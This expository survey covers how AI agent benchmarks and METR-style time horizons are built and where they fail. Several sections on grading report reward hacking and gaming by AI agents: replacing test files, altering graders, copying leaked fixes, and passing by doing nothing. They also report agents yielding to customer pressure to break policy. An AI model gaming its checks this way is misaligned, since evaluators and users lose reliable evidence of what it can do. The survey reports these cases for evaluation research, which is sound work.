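A benchmark can also test nearly the same procedure repeatedly. In τ²-Bench, an agent uses software tools to help simulated customers of an airline, a shop or a telecoms company. The airline part has 50 tasks, but their reference solutions use only 30 different sequences of tools. In *A Matter of TASTE*, Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026) trace this to the usual way of writing tasks, in which an author thinks of a scenario and then works out which tools it needs, so the variety of tool sequences depends on which scenarios the author thinks of.

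Their method, TASTE, starts from the tools. A simple statistical model builds a sequence by choosing each tool according to the two before it:

probability of the next tool ∝ (S⁺ ÷ S⁻)^T

S⁺ is how often that tool follows the previous two in sequences that a language model judged plausible, and S⁻ is how often it follows them in sequences judged implausible. T controls how strongly the method favours tools with a high ratio of S⁺ to S⁻. Changing a reservation right after cancelling it, for example, would have a low ratio. In the airline domain, 6.7% of randomly assembled sequences were plausible, compared with 86.7% of those from the trained model.

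TASTE then draws 2,000 sequences, groups similar ones and takes one from each group. A language model writes a customer request and database records to fit each sequence. An agent checks that the task is possible by attempting it with a shuffled and partly blanked-out copy of the solution. Finally, a language model makes the task harder, for example by making the customer vague or mistaken, or by adding decoys to the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

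All 50 new airline tasks have different tool sequences. Most agents did worse on the new tasks. With GPT-5.2 simulating the customer, Gemini 3 Flash's score fell from 82% to 56% on the airline tasks, from 87% to 55% in retail and from 94% to 61% in telecoms. The team examined the 15 new tasks that no agent had solved and judged them all valid.

The new tasks are more difficult as well as more varied, so variety alone cannot explain the drop. When Keren and colleagues compared tasks before and after the last step, success was 36–55% lower afterwards with the model they chose for the job, so vague customers and decoys could account for most of the drop. Tasks can also be varied without being representative. Keren and colleagues did not take the tool sequences from records of airline customers' requests, and any estimate of how much customer service an agent could handle should give common requests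 more weight than rare ones.

### What a narrow benchmark can still show

A narrow benchmark with a fixed set of tasks can still show whether new systems do better than old ones, even if it doesn't represent any occupation. *HealthAgentBench* reports steady improvement from one generation of models to the next on its 75 healthcare tasks. On SWE-Bench Pro, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Every model was tested on the same tasks, including the broken ones, so the defects alone are unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

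Rankings also tend to change less than scores when the tasks change. Terminal-Bench published results for six models on versions 2.1 and 3.0. All six scored at least 50 percentage points lower on the newer version, but 12 of the 15 pairs of models stayed in the same order. When Guo and colleagues removed the 26 easiest questions from AGORA, the leading models each lost three or four points and their ranking did not change.

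Scores on the original tasks sometimes fail to show a large difference between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tied at 72% on the original airline tasks when Gemini 3 Flash played the customer, but on the TASTE version Gemini 3 Flash scored 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 64%.

A fixed set also loses value if its tasks or solutions get into the training data, because a higher score may then reflect memorization. OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024 as a cleaner version of SWE-bench. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark "increasingly contaminated" and recommends SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after finding the broken tasks.

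The defence therefore supports claims such as "this system passed more of these tasks than last year's system did", provided that the tasks and graders stayed the same and the solutions did not leak. Hua and colleagues similarly consider narrow scores valid for what the benchmark was designed to test. The defence does not support "this system can do 34% of command-line work", or even claims about how much better one system is in general, because the gap between two systems can differ between versions of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by 12.7 points on version 3.0.

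## Measuring task difficulty in human time

A success rate of 60% means little unless the reader knows how hard the tasks were. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed measuring difficulty by the time a skilled person needs for each task. A system's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which its predicted success rate is 50%. A system with a four-hour horizon should pass about half its runs on tasks that take people four hours, more on shorter tasks and fewer on longer ones.

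The scale depends on the finding that, on METR's mostly software-related tasks, the time people need strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. METR attributes this to agents having more trouble stringing together a long sequence of actions than carrying out any single step.

### Timing people and fitting the curve

Most published horizons are based on Time Horizon 1.1, a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Of these, 66 are single steps that take people a few seconds, 157 take between about a minute and 30 hours, and 5 are machine-learning research problems that take at least eight hours.

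METR times paid contractors as they attempt the tasks. The contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the times for only the successful attempts, which gives less weight to very slow ones than an ordinary average does. If three people take one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two hours and 20 minutes. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically gets about four attempts, but 29% of the tasks have no valid human time. METR uses an expert's figure for those.

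To test an agent, METR then puts a model in a scaffold, adjusts the scaffold on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the agent six or more times on every task in the main set. A program scores each run as a pass or a fail. Reviewers look for runs that passed by exploiting the grader and correct those runs' scores. Nobody helps the agent during a run, so the resulting success rates are unassisted.

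The last step is to fit a curve that relates success to human time:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−b × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the system's 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the formula gives 1/2, or 50%. METR chooses the h and b that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It gives each task less weight if the task belongs to a large family of similar ones.

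Suppose a system has h = 4 hours and b = 0.6. A one-hour task is two doublings shorter than the horizon, so log₂ 4 − log₂ 1 = 2 and the predicted success rate is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.2)), or 77%. An eight-hour task is one doubling longer than the horizon, which gives 1 ÷ (1 + exp(0.6)), or 35%. To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8 and solve for t:

80% horizon = h ÷ 2^(ln 4 ÷ b) = 4 hours ÷ 2^2.31 ≈ 48 minutes

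The slope matters as much as the horizon. A second system with the same four-hour horizon but a slope of 1.2 would be much more reliable on short tasks and less reliable on long ones.

| | b = 0.6 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on one-hour tasks | 77% | 92% |
| Success on four-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
| Success on eight-hour tasks | 35% | 23% |
| 80% horizon | 48 minutes | 1 hour 48 minutes |

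The first system would score 77% on a benchmark of one-hour tasks and 35% on one of eight-hour tasks. If the curve were exactly right, the system's horizon would be four hours on both. A horizon therefore corrects for the mix of short and long tasks in a benchmark, but not for the kinds of work those tasks involve.

A predicted rate of 50% is also an average over tasks, and few individual tasks have a success rate near 50%. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 passed about a third on every attempt, failed about a third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest. Human time does not capture whatever distinguishes the tasks it always passed from those it always failed.

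### What a horizon does not measure

In January 2026 Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote a note for METR about how people misread the paper's results. Kwa defines a horizon as the amount of serial human labour that a system can replace with a 50% success rate. This is different from the agent's running time, because agents are usually several times faster than people when they succeed. The labour must be serial, so METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems, which a thousand people could do at the same time, as a thousand-hour task.

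People also overstate how precise the figures are. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, so the top of the interval is 11 times the bottom. METR calculates the interval by repeatedly redrawing the task families, tasks and runs at random and refitting the curve each time, so the interval is wide when a few tasks have a lot of influence. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical post from December 2025, counted only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range the best models had reached that year. Kwa does not know whether the true figure for Opus 4.5 is nearer 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are a little more precise, because models tend to do well on the same tasks, but Kwa sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

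Horizons also differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. When METR applied the same method to other domains, it found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. At that ratio, a model with a four-hour horizon in software would have a horizon of about two to six minutes in visual computer use. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

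A horizon is meaningless for some sets of tasks. OpenAI found that on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success, although price should roughly track the hours an engineer needs. Nguyen and Fithian mention a similar problem in METR's own work on video understanding, where human time and success had a low correlation. In the formula, this means the slope is close to zero, so the curve is almost flat and could cross 50% nearly anywhere.

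A manager also can't hand over every task of up to four hours to a system with a four-hour horizon. The first system in the table above fails almost a quarter of one-hour tasks. If the same curve held at very high success rates, its 98% horizon would be under three minutes, though METR does not publish figures for success rates that high. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with errors in well under 1% of them. Doubling the horizon does not double automation either, because even if an agent needs half as many interventions, its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and each will take a person longer to fix.

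The most important limit for claims about autonomy is one Kwa raises about very long horizons. METR's tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, whereas most projects that last months involve collaboration. A three-year horizon could therefore mean that an agent can replace someone who gets normal feedback from a manager for three years, or that it can do the whole project with no feedback. Kwa thinks there is no right answer, because no task in the suite separates the two. A horizon measures difficulty when the agent gets complete instructions at the start and nobody is available afterwards.

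Kwa still stands by the main results. Horizons turn a benchmark score into something people can compare with human work, and because they span several orders of magnitude, even imprecise estimates show how quickly agents are improving on software and research tasks. Kwa thinks the most important numbers in the original paper were the long-run doubling time of six to seven months and 2030, the year when that trend reaches a month of work (167 hours), and that the exact horizon of any particular model mattered much less.

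### How far the curve affects the answer

In a further note for METR in March 2026, Alexander Barry examined the choices behind the calculation. METR had just corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, where a penalty term made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

In one test, Barry took the data for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was then about 12 hours, and changed it so that the model passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which also almost doubled the model's 80% horizon, to over two hours.

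Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A version in which every model shares one slope predicted unseen tasks best, which suggests that METR has too little data to estimate a separate slope for each model. The changes in horizon mostly stay within the published intervals. Barry thinks the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the choice of curve. For example, when Barry removed the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning research problems.

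Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, questioned the assumption underneath all of these fits. METR's formula treats every doubling of human time as the same increase in difficulty for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, and let the data determine how difficulty changes with human time:

log-odds of success = ability of the model − β × difficulty of the task

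expected difficulty of the task = f(log₂ t)

In METR's version, f is a straight line, while the other version allows any smooth curve that never falls. That curve turned out to be nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so a 30-minute task was hardly more difficult for the models than a 2-minute one. A fairly small improvement can therefore raise a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, but raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger one.

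The way people spend their time on short tasks may be part of the explanation. METR watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time adds to a task's length without making the task harder.

The new curve predicted unseen results better than METR's, mainly for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the two approaches gave nearly the same answers. The flat region is therefore a reason to distrust comparisons among older models, but a much weaker one to distrust recent horizons. Nguyen and Fithian also found that their estimates of each model's ability, once rescaled, matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), a closer match than they got with the horizons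 they calculated themselves. So METR's graph may be a good record of ability on this suite even where its labels in minutes and hours are misleading.

*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler (2026)* used a public collection of mathematical programming problems to compare METR's time horizon formula with one in which success decays exponentially with the time humans need. The two formulas gave closely matching rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude. The paper still treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark, because they depend on the people chosen for comparison and on the kind of problem.

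### Whose time counts

The human times are imprecise. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of four. Averaging several attempts reduces the error. Errors this large affect the longest tasks most, because a task can rank among the longest partly because its time was overestimated. Capping every task at eight hours lowered recent horizons by 10–15%. A statistical correction for the noise lowered the horizon of Opus 4.6 by roughly 25–40%, though Barry warns against relying on that figure.

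Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes the harshest criticism of the human times. It concentrates on the original suite, in which 286 successful attempts covered 97 of the tasks, or about three per task. METR recruited the contractors mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them by the hour, with bonuses for success and speed. Only the fastest person on a task could win the speed bonus, so most contractors could earn more by working slowly. They also lacked the background knowledge an employee would have. When METR timed people on problems from its own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors.

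METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work such as a changing environment or mistakes that are hard to undo. Witkin further objects that no model in the original paper passed more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin also checked 35 task families and found that 11 had published solutions, which models might have memorised.

METR accepts part of this. In its guidance, it compares the contractors to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, and says its human times probably overstate how long experts need. If the 5- to 18-fold gap held for other tasks, work that takes a contractor four hours would take someone who knew the code between 13 and 48 minutes. In that case, "four hours of human work" would be a poor description of a four-hour horizon unless the speaker specified which humans.

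Memorisation looks like a smaller problem. When Barry excluded the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, in either direction. Opus 4.6 was the exception, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Defenders of the graph usually argue that errors in the human times affect every model alike, so they shift the horizons without changing how fast the horizons grow. Witkin replies that the errors may vary with task length, because experts might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones. Correcting for this would narrow the range of task times and slow the apparent growth.

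A simple calculation shows how much is at stake. Suppose the correct human time is

t′ = c × t^a

where t is METR's figure. Horizons change in the same way, so the corrected doubling time is the old one divided by a. The constant c has no effect on it: if every task really takes a fifth as long, every horizon is five times shorter and the trend is unchanged. The exponent a does have an effect. With c = 1, t in minutes and a = 0.8, a one-minute task stays at one minute while a 1,000-minute task shrinks to about 250. A doubling time of four months would then become five. To stretch four months to eight, a would have to be 0.5, and the 1,000-minute task would really take about 32 minutes.

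Witkin is therefore right that uneven errors could change the trend, but they would have to be very uneven to change it much. Kwa similarly argues that because METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, even errors that grow with length would have little effect on the doubling time over the whole period. Trends over shorter periods are more sensitive to such errors. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that most of the longer tasks have no timed human attempts. If METR's staff consistently misjudged how long those tasks take, part of the acceleration they measured in 2025 could be an error.

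The most direct test so far appeared on 29 November 2026. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated METR's analysis with the human times treated as uncertain. Doubling times moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less stable:

| Change to the analysis | Effect on horizons |
|---|---|
| Include random uncertainty in the human times | Confidence intervals widen by 14% |
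| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people | Horizons shift by a factor of 2.3 either way |
| Take failed human attempts into account | Horizons rise by 28–47% |

A factor of 2.3 would put a four-hour horizon between about 1 hour 45 minutes and just over nine hours. The last row conflicts with Witkin's view that METR's human times are too long. When a person gives up after five hours, the task would have taken them longer than that, but METR's method discards this information.

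One bias could still affect the estimated doubling time. If METR assigned more skilled people to the harder tasks, its time estimates for long tasks would be too low, and AI time horizons would be growing faster than the graph shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

A reader of Transformer, which published Witkin's essay, raised a different objection. The graph clearly contains some information, the reader argued, so the right response is to work out how much and make predictions that could settle the dispute. The same reader pointed to METR's follow-up work, which found similar exponential trends in other domains. Witkin answered that anyone who already believes AI is improving at software engineering should not update their beliefs at all. Witkin thought the other benchmarks had the same faults, since many of their human times are guesses and AI companies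 train their models heavily for all of them.

That last point is fair, and reanalyzing METR's data cannot resolve it. But "no update" is too strong a conclusion about the trend on METR's suite, which has persisted through changes to the curve, the tasks and the human times. Witkin's argument is much stronger against quoting a single model's horizon as a fact about what "humans" take hours to do.

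### The trend and the November 2026 update

The original paper found that horizons doubled about every seven months, which is a factor of 3.3 each year. METR (2026) released the Time Horizon 1.1 suite in January and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. Most of the new figures fell within the old intervals, but horizons grew faster among recent models, doubling about every four months, or a factor of eight each year.

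In February 2026, Jonas Moss fitted four plausible growth curves to the data in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. All four matched past results about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future, so a good fit to past results doesn't show how long such a trend will last.

Meanwhile, few tasks were still hard enough to test the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explained that the suite has few very long tasks and that their human times are more often guesses. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

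METR published new results on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports tests of public models on abilities relevant to AI research. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That pace would multiply them by ten each year.

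| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | about 4 minutes | not stated | Nguyen and Fithian |
| GPT-5 | about 2 hours 17 minutes | not stated | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra | about a working week | not stated | Faisal |

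The rows come from different versions of the suite and of the fitting method, so small differences between them mean little. The overall growth is far too large for those changes to explain. Growth has also been faster than careful forecasts predicted. In January 2026, Cotra's median prediction for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, or one working week.

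The long-run trend that Kwa defended now looks too slow as well. Going from 40 hours to a month of work (167 hours) takes just over two doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, horizons would reach a month in the middle of 2027, well before 2030. This projection assumes that the relationship between human time and difficulty continues beyond the task lengths METR had previously tested, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why it should. New, longer tasks could include another range where difficulty barely rises with human time, in which horizons would shoot up without much improvement in the models, or a range where difficulty rises steeply, in which horizons would stall. The human times for the longest new tasks are also estimates, so the latest horizons depend on the least reliable part of the scale.

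The models did worse on the update's tests of work that calls for judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score, and Newsroom America reported that the researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. A likely reason is how companies train them. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well in programming and mathematics because a program can check the answer. It is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to appear, as in choosing a research direction. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more open-ended tests and was not surprised by the results.

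These results limit what we can conclude from a time horizon of one working week. The horizon describes tasks with clear instructions and an answer that a program can check, whereas a week of research also includes deciding what to work on and judging whether the result is any good. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds far shorter horizons in OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work than METR's trend implies.

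## What counts as completing a task

Success rates and time horizons both depend on a grader judging whether each run succeeded, and graders make mistakes. They can accept a run in which the agent did not do the work properly (a false pass) or reject one in which it did (a false fail).

### How grading errors change a score

If a grader makes each error at a steady rate, the score follows from a short formula:

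observed success rate = true rate × (1 − false-fail rate) + (1 − true rate) × false-pass rate

Suppose an agent does the work properly in 40 of 100 runs, and the grader rejects 10% of the good runs and accepts 25% of the bad ones. The grader then passes 36 good runs and 15 bad ones, so the agent scores 51%. Someone who relied on those passes would receive defective work in 15 of 51 cases, or about 29% of the time.

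The same grader raises the scores of weak agents and lowers those of strong ones. An agent with a true rate of 10% would score 31.5%, about three times its true rate, while one with a true rate of 90% would score 83.5%. The gap between them would shrink from 80 points to 52. The two agents would still rank in the correct order, provided that the grader's error rates are the same for both.

Audits of benchmarks seldom measure these rates directly. Auditors usually start from the verdicts and report what share of the passes, or of the fails, was wrong. In the example, 25% of bad runs pass, but 29% of passes are bad (15 of 51). Figures of this kind need a different formula:

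true rate = observed rate × share of passes that are sound + (1 − observed rate) × share of fails that are wrong

Here the formula gives 0.51 × 36/51 + 0.49 × 4/49, which is again 40%. An audit that checks only passes or only fails provides just one of the two fractions in the formula.

### What each kind of grader can miss

| Grader | What it checks | Bad work can pass if | Good work can fail if |
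|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | The code gives the right results on chosen inputs | No test uses an input that exposes the fault | A test requires a detail the instructions never mention |
| Final-state check | Files, records or settings match a target at the end | Nothing needed to change, or the check ignores damage elsewhere | The task has several good end states and the check accepts one |
| Text matching | The answer equals or contains a reference answer | The agent lists every possible answer | The agent words the right answer differently |
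| Model judge | The output satisfies a written rubric | The judge accepts an empty or merely plausible answer | The judge lacks evidence, such as screenshots |
| Human review | An expert would accept the work | The reviewer does not run or measure it | The reviewer dislikes the style |

SWE-bench uses unit tests to decide whether an agent has completed a task. The agent receives a description of a fault in a real open-source project and the code from before the fault was repaired. Its change to the code, called a patch, passes if it makes the tests for that fault succeed without breaking tests that already worked. As Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *SWE-ABS*, the project's developers wrote those tests to check their own repair, not to tell every correct patch from every incorrect one. In one task, the agent had to change how the web framework Django passes a database password to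 another program. The password must be text, but the tests used only passwords that were already text. Yu and colleagues found 25 patches that passed without converting other kinds of password to text.

Partial credit, which TheAgentCompany uses for its second score, can be combined with any of these graders. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) describes 100 programming tasks. Their graders award points for separate criteria and also check for "blockers", faults that would make a project refuse the change. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 67.3%. But on 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs, so no model reliably completed more than 20. Before using the graders, Pigott required each one to give an expert's solution a score of 1 and untouched code a score of 0. For nearly half the tasks, the grader also had to correctly classify extra patches, some of them lazy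 or deliberately deceptive.

### Credit for doing nothing

Checks like Pigott's are fairly new. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, drew up an Agentic Benchmark Checklist and applied it to ten open-source benchmarks, most of which leading AI developers had used between January 2024 and March 2025. The checklist covers task validity, which means that an agent can succeed at a task if and only if it has the ability under test, and outcome validity, which means that a positive verdict indicates success. Seven of the benchmarks violated task validity, seven violated outcome validity, and all ten had weaknesses in how they reported results.

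The best-known case is τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. Some of its simulated customers ask for things the agent must refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The grader compares the final database with a target, and a correct refusal should leave the database unchanged. An empty response also leaves it unchanged, so it passes. Such requests make up 38% of the airline tasks, so an agent that does nothing scores 38%, higher than the 35% scored by an agent using GPT-4o. In another 2%, the grader checks for a piece of text from the database, and an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

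Zhu and colleagues found varied faults elsewhere:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer | Agents could find and replace the test files | An agent could score 100% without solving anything |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | Text matching ignored irrelevant additions, and a model judge accepted empty replies | 1.4 to 5.2 points too high |
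| OSWorld (desktop software) | Live websites had changed, which broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks | 28 points too low for one agent on those tasks |

The KernelBench figure comes from re-examining code that agents actually produced, while the SWE-Lancer and τ-bench figures show what a useless agent could score. An ordinary agent might gain much less from the same faults. For example, an agent that tries to help with a non-refundable ticket and wrongly changes it still fails.

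Several of these benchmarks now have repaired versions. Keren and colleagues, who built harder tasks on top of τ²-Bench, mention that τ-Bench Verified corrects dozens of invalid tasks. WebArena and OSWorld also have "Verified" versions. Zhu and colleagues repaired CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on websites. Its grader had counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database log, even if the command never ran, which raised scores by 32.5 points. Agents could also reach a server by a shortcut, which had added another 10 points. Scores from before the repairs still circulate, so interpreting a score requires knowing which version of the benchmark was used.

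### Good work that graders reject

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, looked for the opposite error, in which a benchmark scores a success as a failure. In July 2026 they took 150 public runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. Two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, judged each run from its reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then independently judged 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

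| Benchmark | Failed runs audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 15.3% |

In one WebArena run, the agent correctly listed the posts that recommended a single book, but the text-matching check marked its answer wrong. One OSWorld task required the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery data. The OSWorld runs used the repaired version of the benchmark, so the repairs had not removed every error.

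If 10.7% of an agent's failures are really successes, as in the whole sample, an agent that scores 30% should gain about 7.5 points and one that scores 80% should gain about 2. False passes would lower both scores, but Dong and colleagues did not look for any because they sampled only failures. Their verdicts are also uncertain, because they varied with the judge and the evidence. On the 104 runs that everyone judged, the share of false fails ranged from 7.7% according to Claude Sonnet to 20.2% according to one group of people. GPT-5.5 found 14 false fails with screenshots and 8 without them.

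A stronger agent's failures are more likely to be caused by faulty grading, because the agent passes most of the sound tasks. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required particular details of the code. For example, one set of tests required a function named "get_annotation", a name that doesn't appear in the instructions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the instructions left out, as in a task that described one fault but had tests for three.

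The audit found 82 flawed tasks, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed. The research organisation Epoch AI had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%. Both rates understate the problem at the top of the leaderboard, because the few tasks that still separate the best agents include many of the flawed ones.

### What agents' logs show

Evaluators can tell which of these errors occurred from a log, but not from a final score. The log records the instructions, the agent's actions, the results it received and the grader's decision. In their May 2026 paper on log analysis, Kirgis and colleagues collected errors that evaluators had found in logs, then ran their own study of the τ-bench airline tasks with 13 models.

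The researchers first searched for suspicious patterns, such as tasks on which almost every agent failed or on which the more capable agents did worse. For each run, two models then read the log, the agent's final answer and the reference answer, without seeing the verdict, and judged whether the run should have passed. Finally, the researchers checked each suspect task by hand and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline policy that the agent had to follow. In eight, the simulated customer's instructions were ambiguous, and another eight had database or grading errors.

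Kirgis and colleagues scored agents by the share of tasks they passed on all five attempts. Removing the faulty tasks, which made up half the set, raised the average from 20.8% to 40.0%, so agents must have averaged about 1.6% on the faulty ones. But a search that starts with tasks agents fail will mostly find passes wrongly graded as failures, and Zhu and colleagues had shown that these airline tasks also gave credit to an agent that did nothing. Because the grading erred in both directions, 40.0% is a better estimate than 20.8% but not a fully corrected one.

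The logs also revealed a difference between two models with similar overall scores, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the customer presses the agent to break company policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

The models that read logs also make mistakes, which is one objection to relying on them. Kirgis and colleagues argue that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than acting sensibly over thousands of steps, and that it costs less than running more tests. They also recommend checking the models' labels against people's. Dong and colleagues' results show why that check is needed. On the 104 runs that people reviewed, agreement between people and models was only 0.19 to 0.32 on the kappa scale, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Those runs were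 harder than average because they included all the disagreements between the two models.

### Shortcuts and leaked answers

Logs are especially useful when an agent passes a task without doing the work. Some agents have found the answer during the run, on a public web page or in a later version of the code that the evaluators had left accessible. Others have altered the program that grades them. In both cases the outcome looks like an ordinary pass. The agent had no help from anyone during the run, but if it copied a developer's existing repair, the pass is poor evidence that it could have produced the repair alone.

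A benchmark score is supposed to predict how an agent will do on new work, for which no repair exists yet. Kirgis and colleagues therefore ask whether an agent would still succeed after a small change to the environment. An agent that depends on a leaked answer would fail once the evaluators removed that answer. Some people would still count its original success, because a programmer who finds an existing repair online has saved time. That is fair when looking things up is part of the job.

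Answers can also leak through training, before the run begins. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its reviewers thought almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that was not explicit in the instructions, and the model's written reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. Every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the instructions for some tasks.

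This does not mean that all recent progress on the benchmark comes from memorisation. *Section 6*, a web summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's gains on SWE-bench remained after Anthropic removed the tasks the model had probably memorised, however strict the filter. Memorisation can raise the scores of both old and new models while a real difference between them remains.

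### Whether maintainers would accept the code

In programming, a more demanding standard than passing tests is acceptance by an open-source project's maintainers, who review each proposed change and decide whether to merge it. Several studies have compared SWE-bench results with stricter tests or with maintainers' decisions.

Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for half of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They looked for code that a repair affected but no test ran, and added tests for it. They then had a language model write incorrect patches that still passed, and added tests to catch those. When they regraded 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents, the new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. If the new grades are right, that agent failed 37.8% of the tasks, and the old tests accepted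 44% of those failures. The drop in rank is less striking, because fewer than three points had separated the top five agents.

The stricter tests also misjudge some patches. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) rechecked 90 of these patches, all for Django. Of the 60 that the stricter tests had rejected, 8 were correct, mostly because a test required some detail of the official fix. Of the 30 that the tests had accepted, 3 were wrong. The sample is too small to replace the 19.8% with a better number, but it suggests that stricter tests still accept some incorrect patches.

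Harder tasks do not guarantee better tests either. Yu and colleagues were able to strengthen the tests for about the same proportion of tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which was much more difficult for agents at the time. In OpenAI's audit of that benchmark, engineers judged that the tests checked too little in 9.4% of the tasks, and AI agents flagged this fault in 4.1%.

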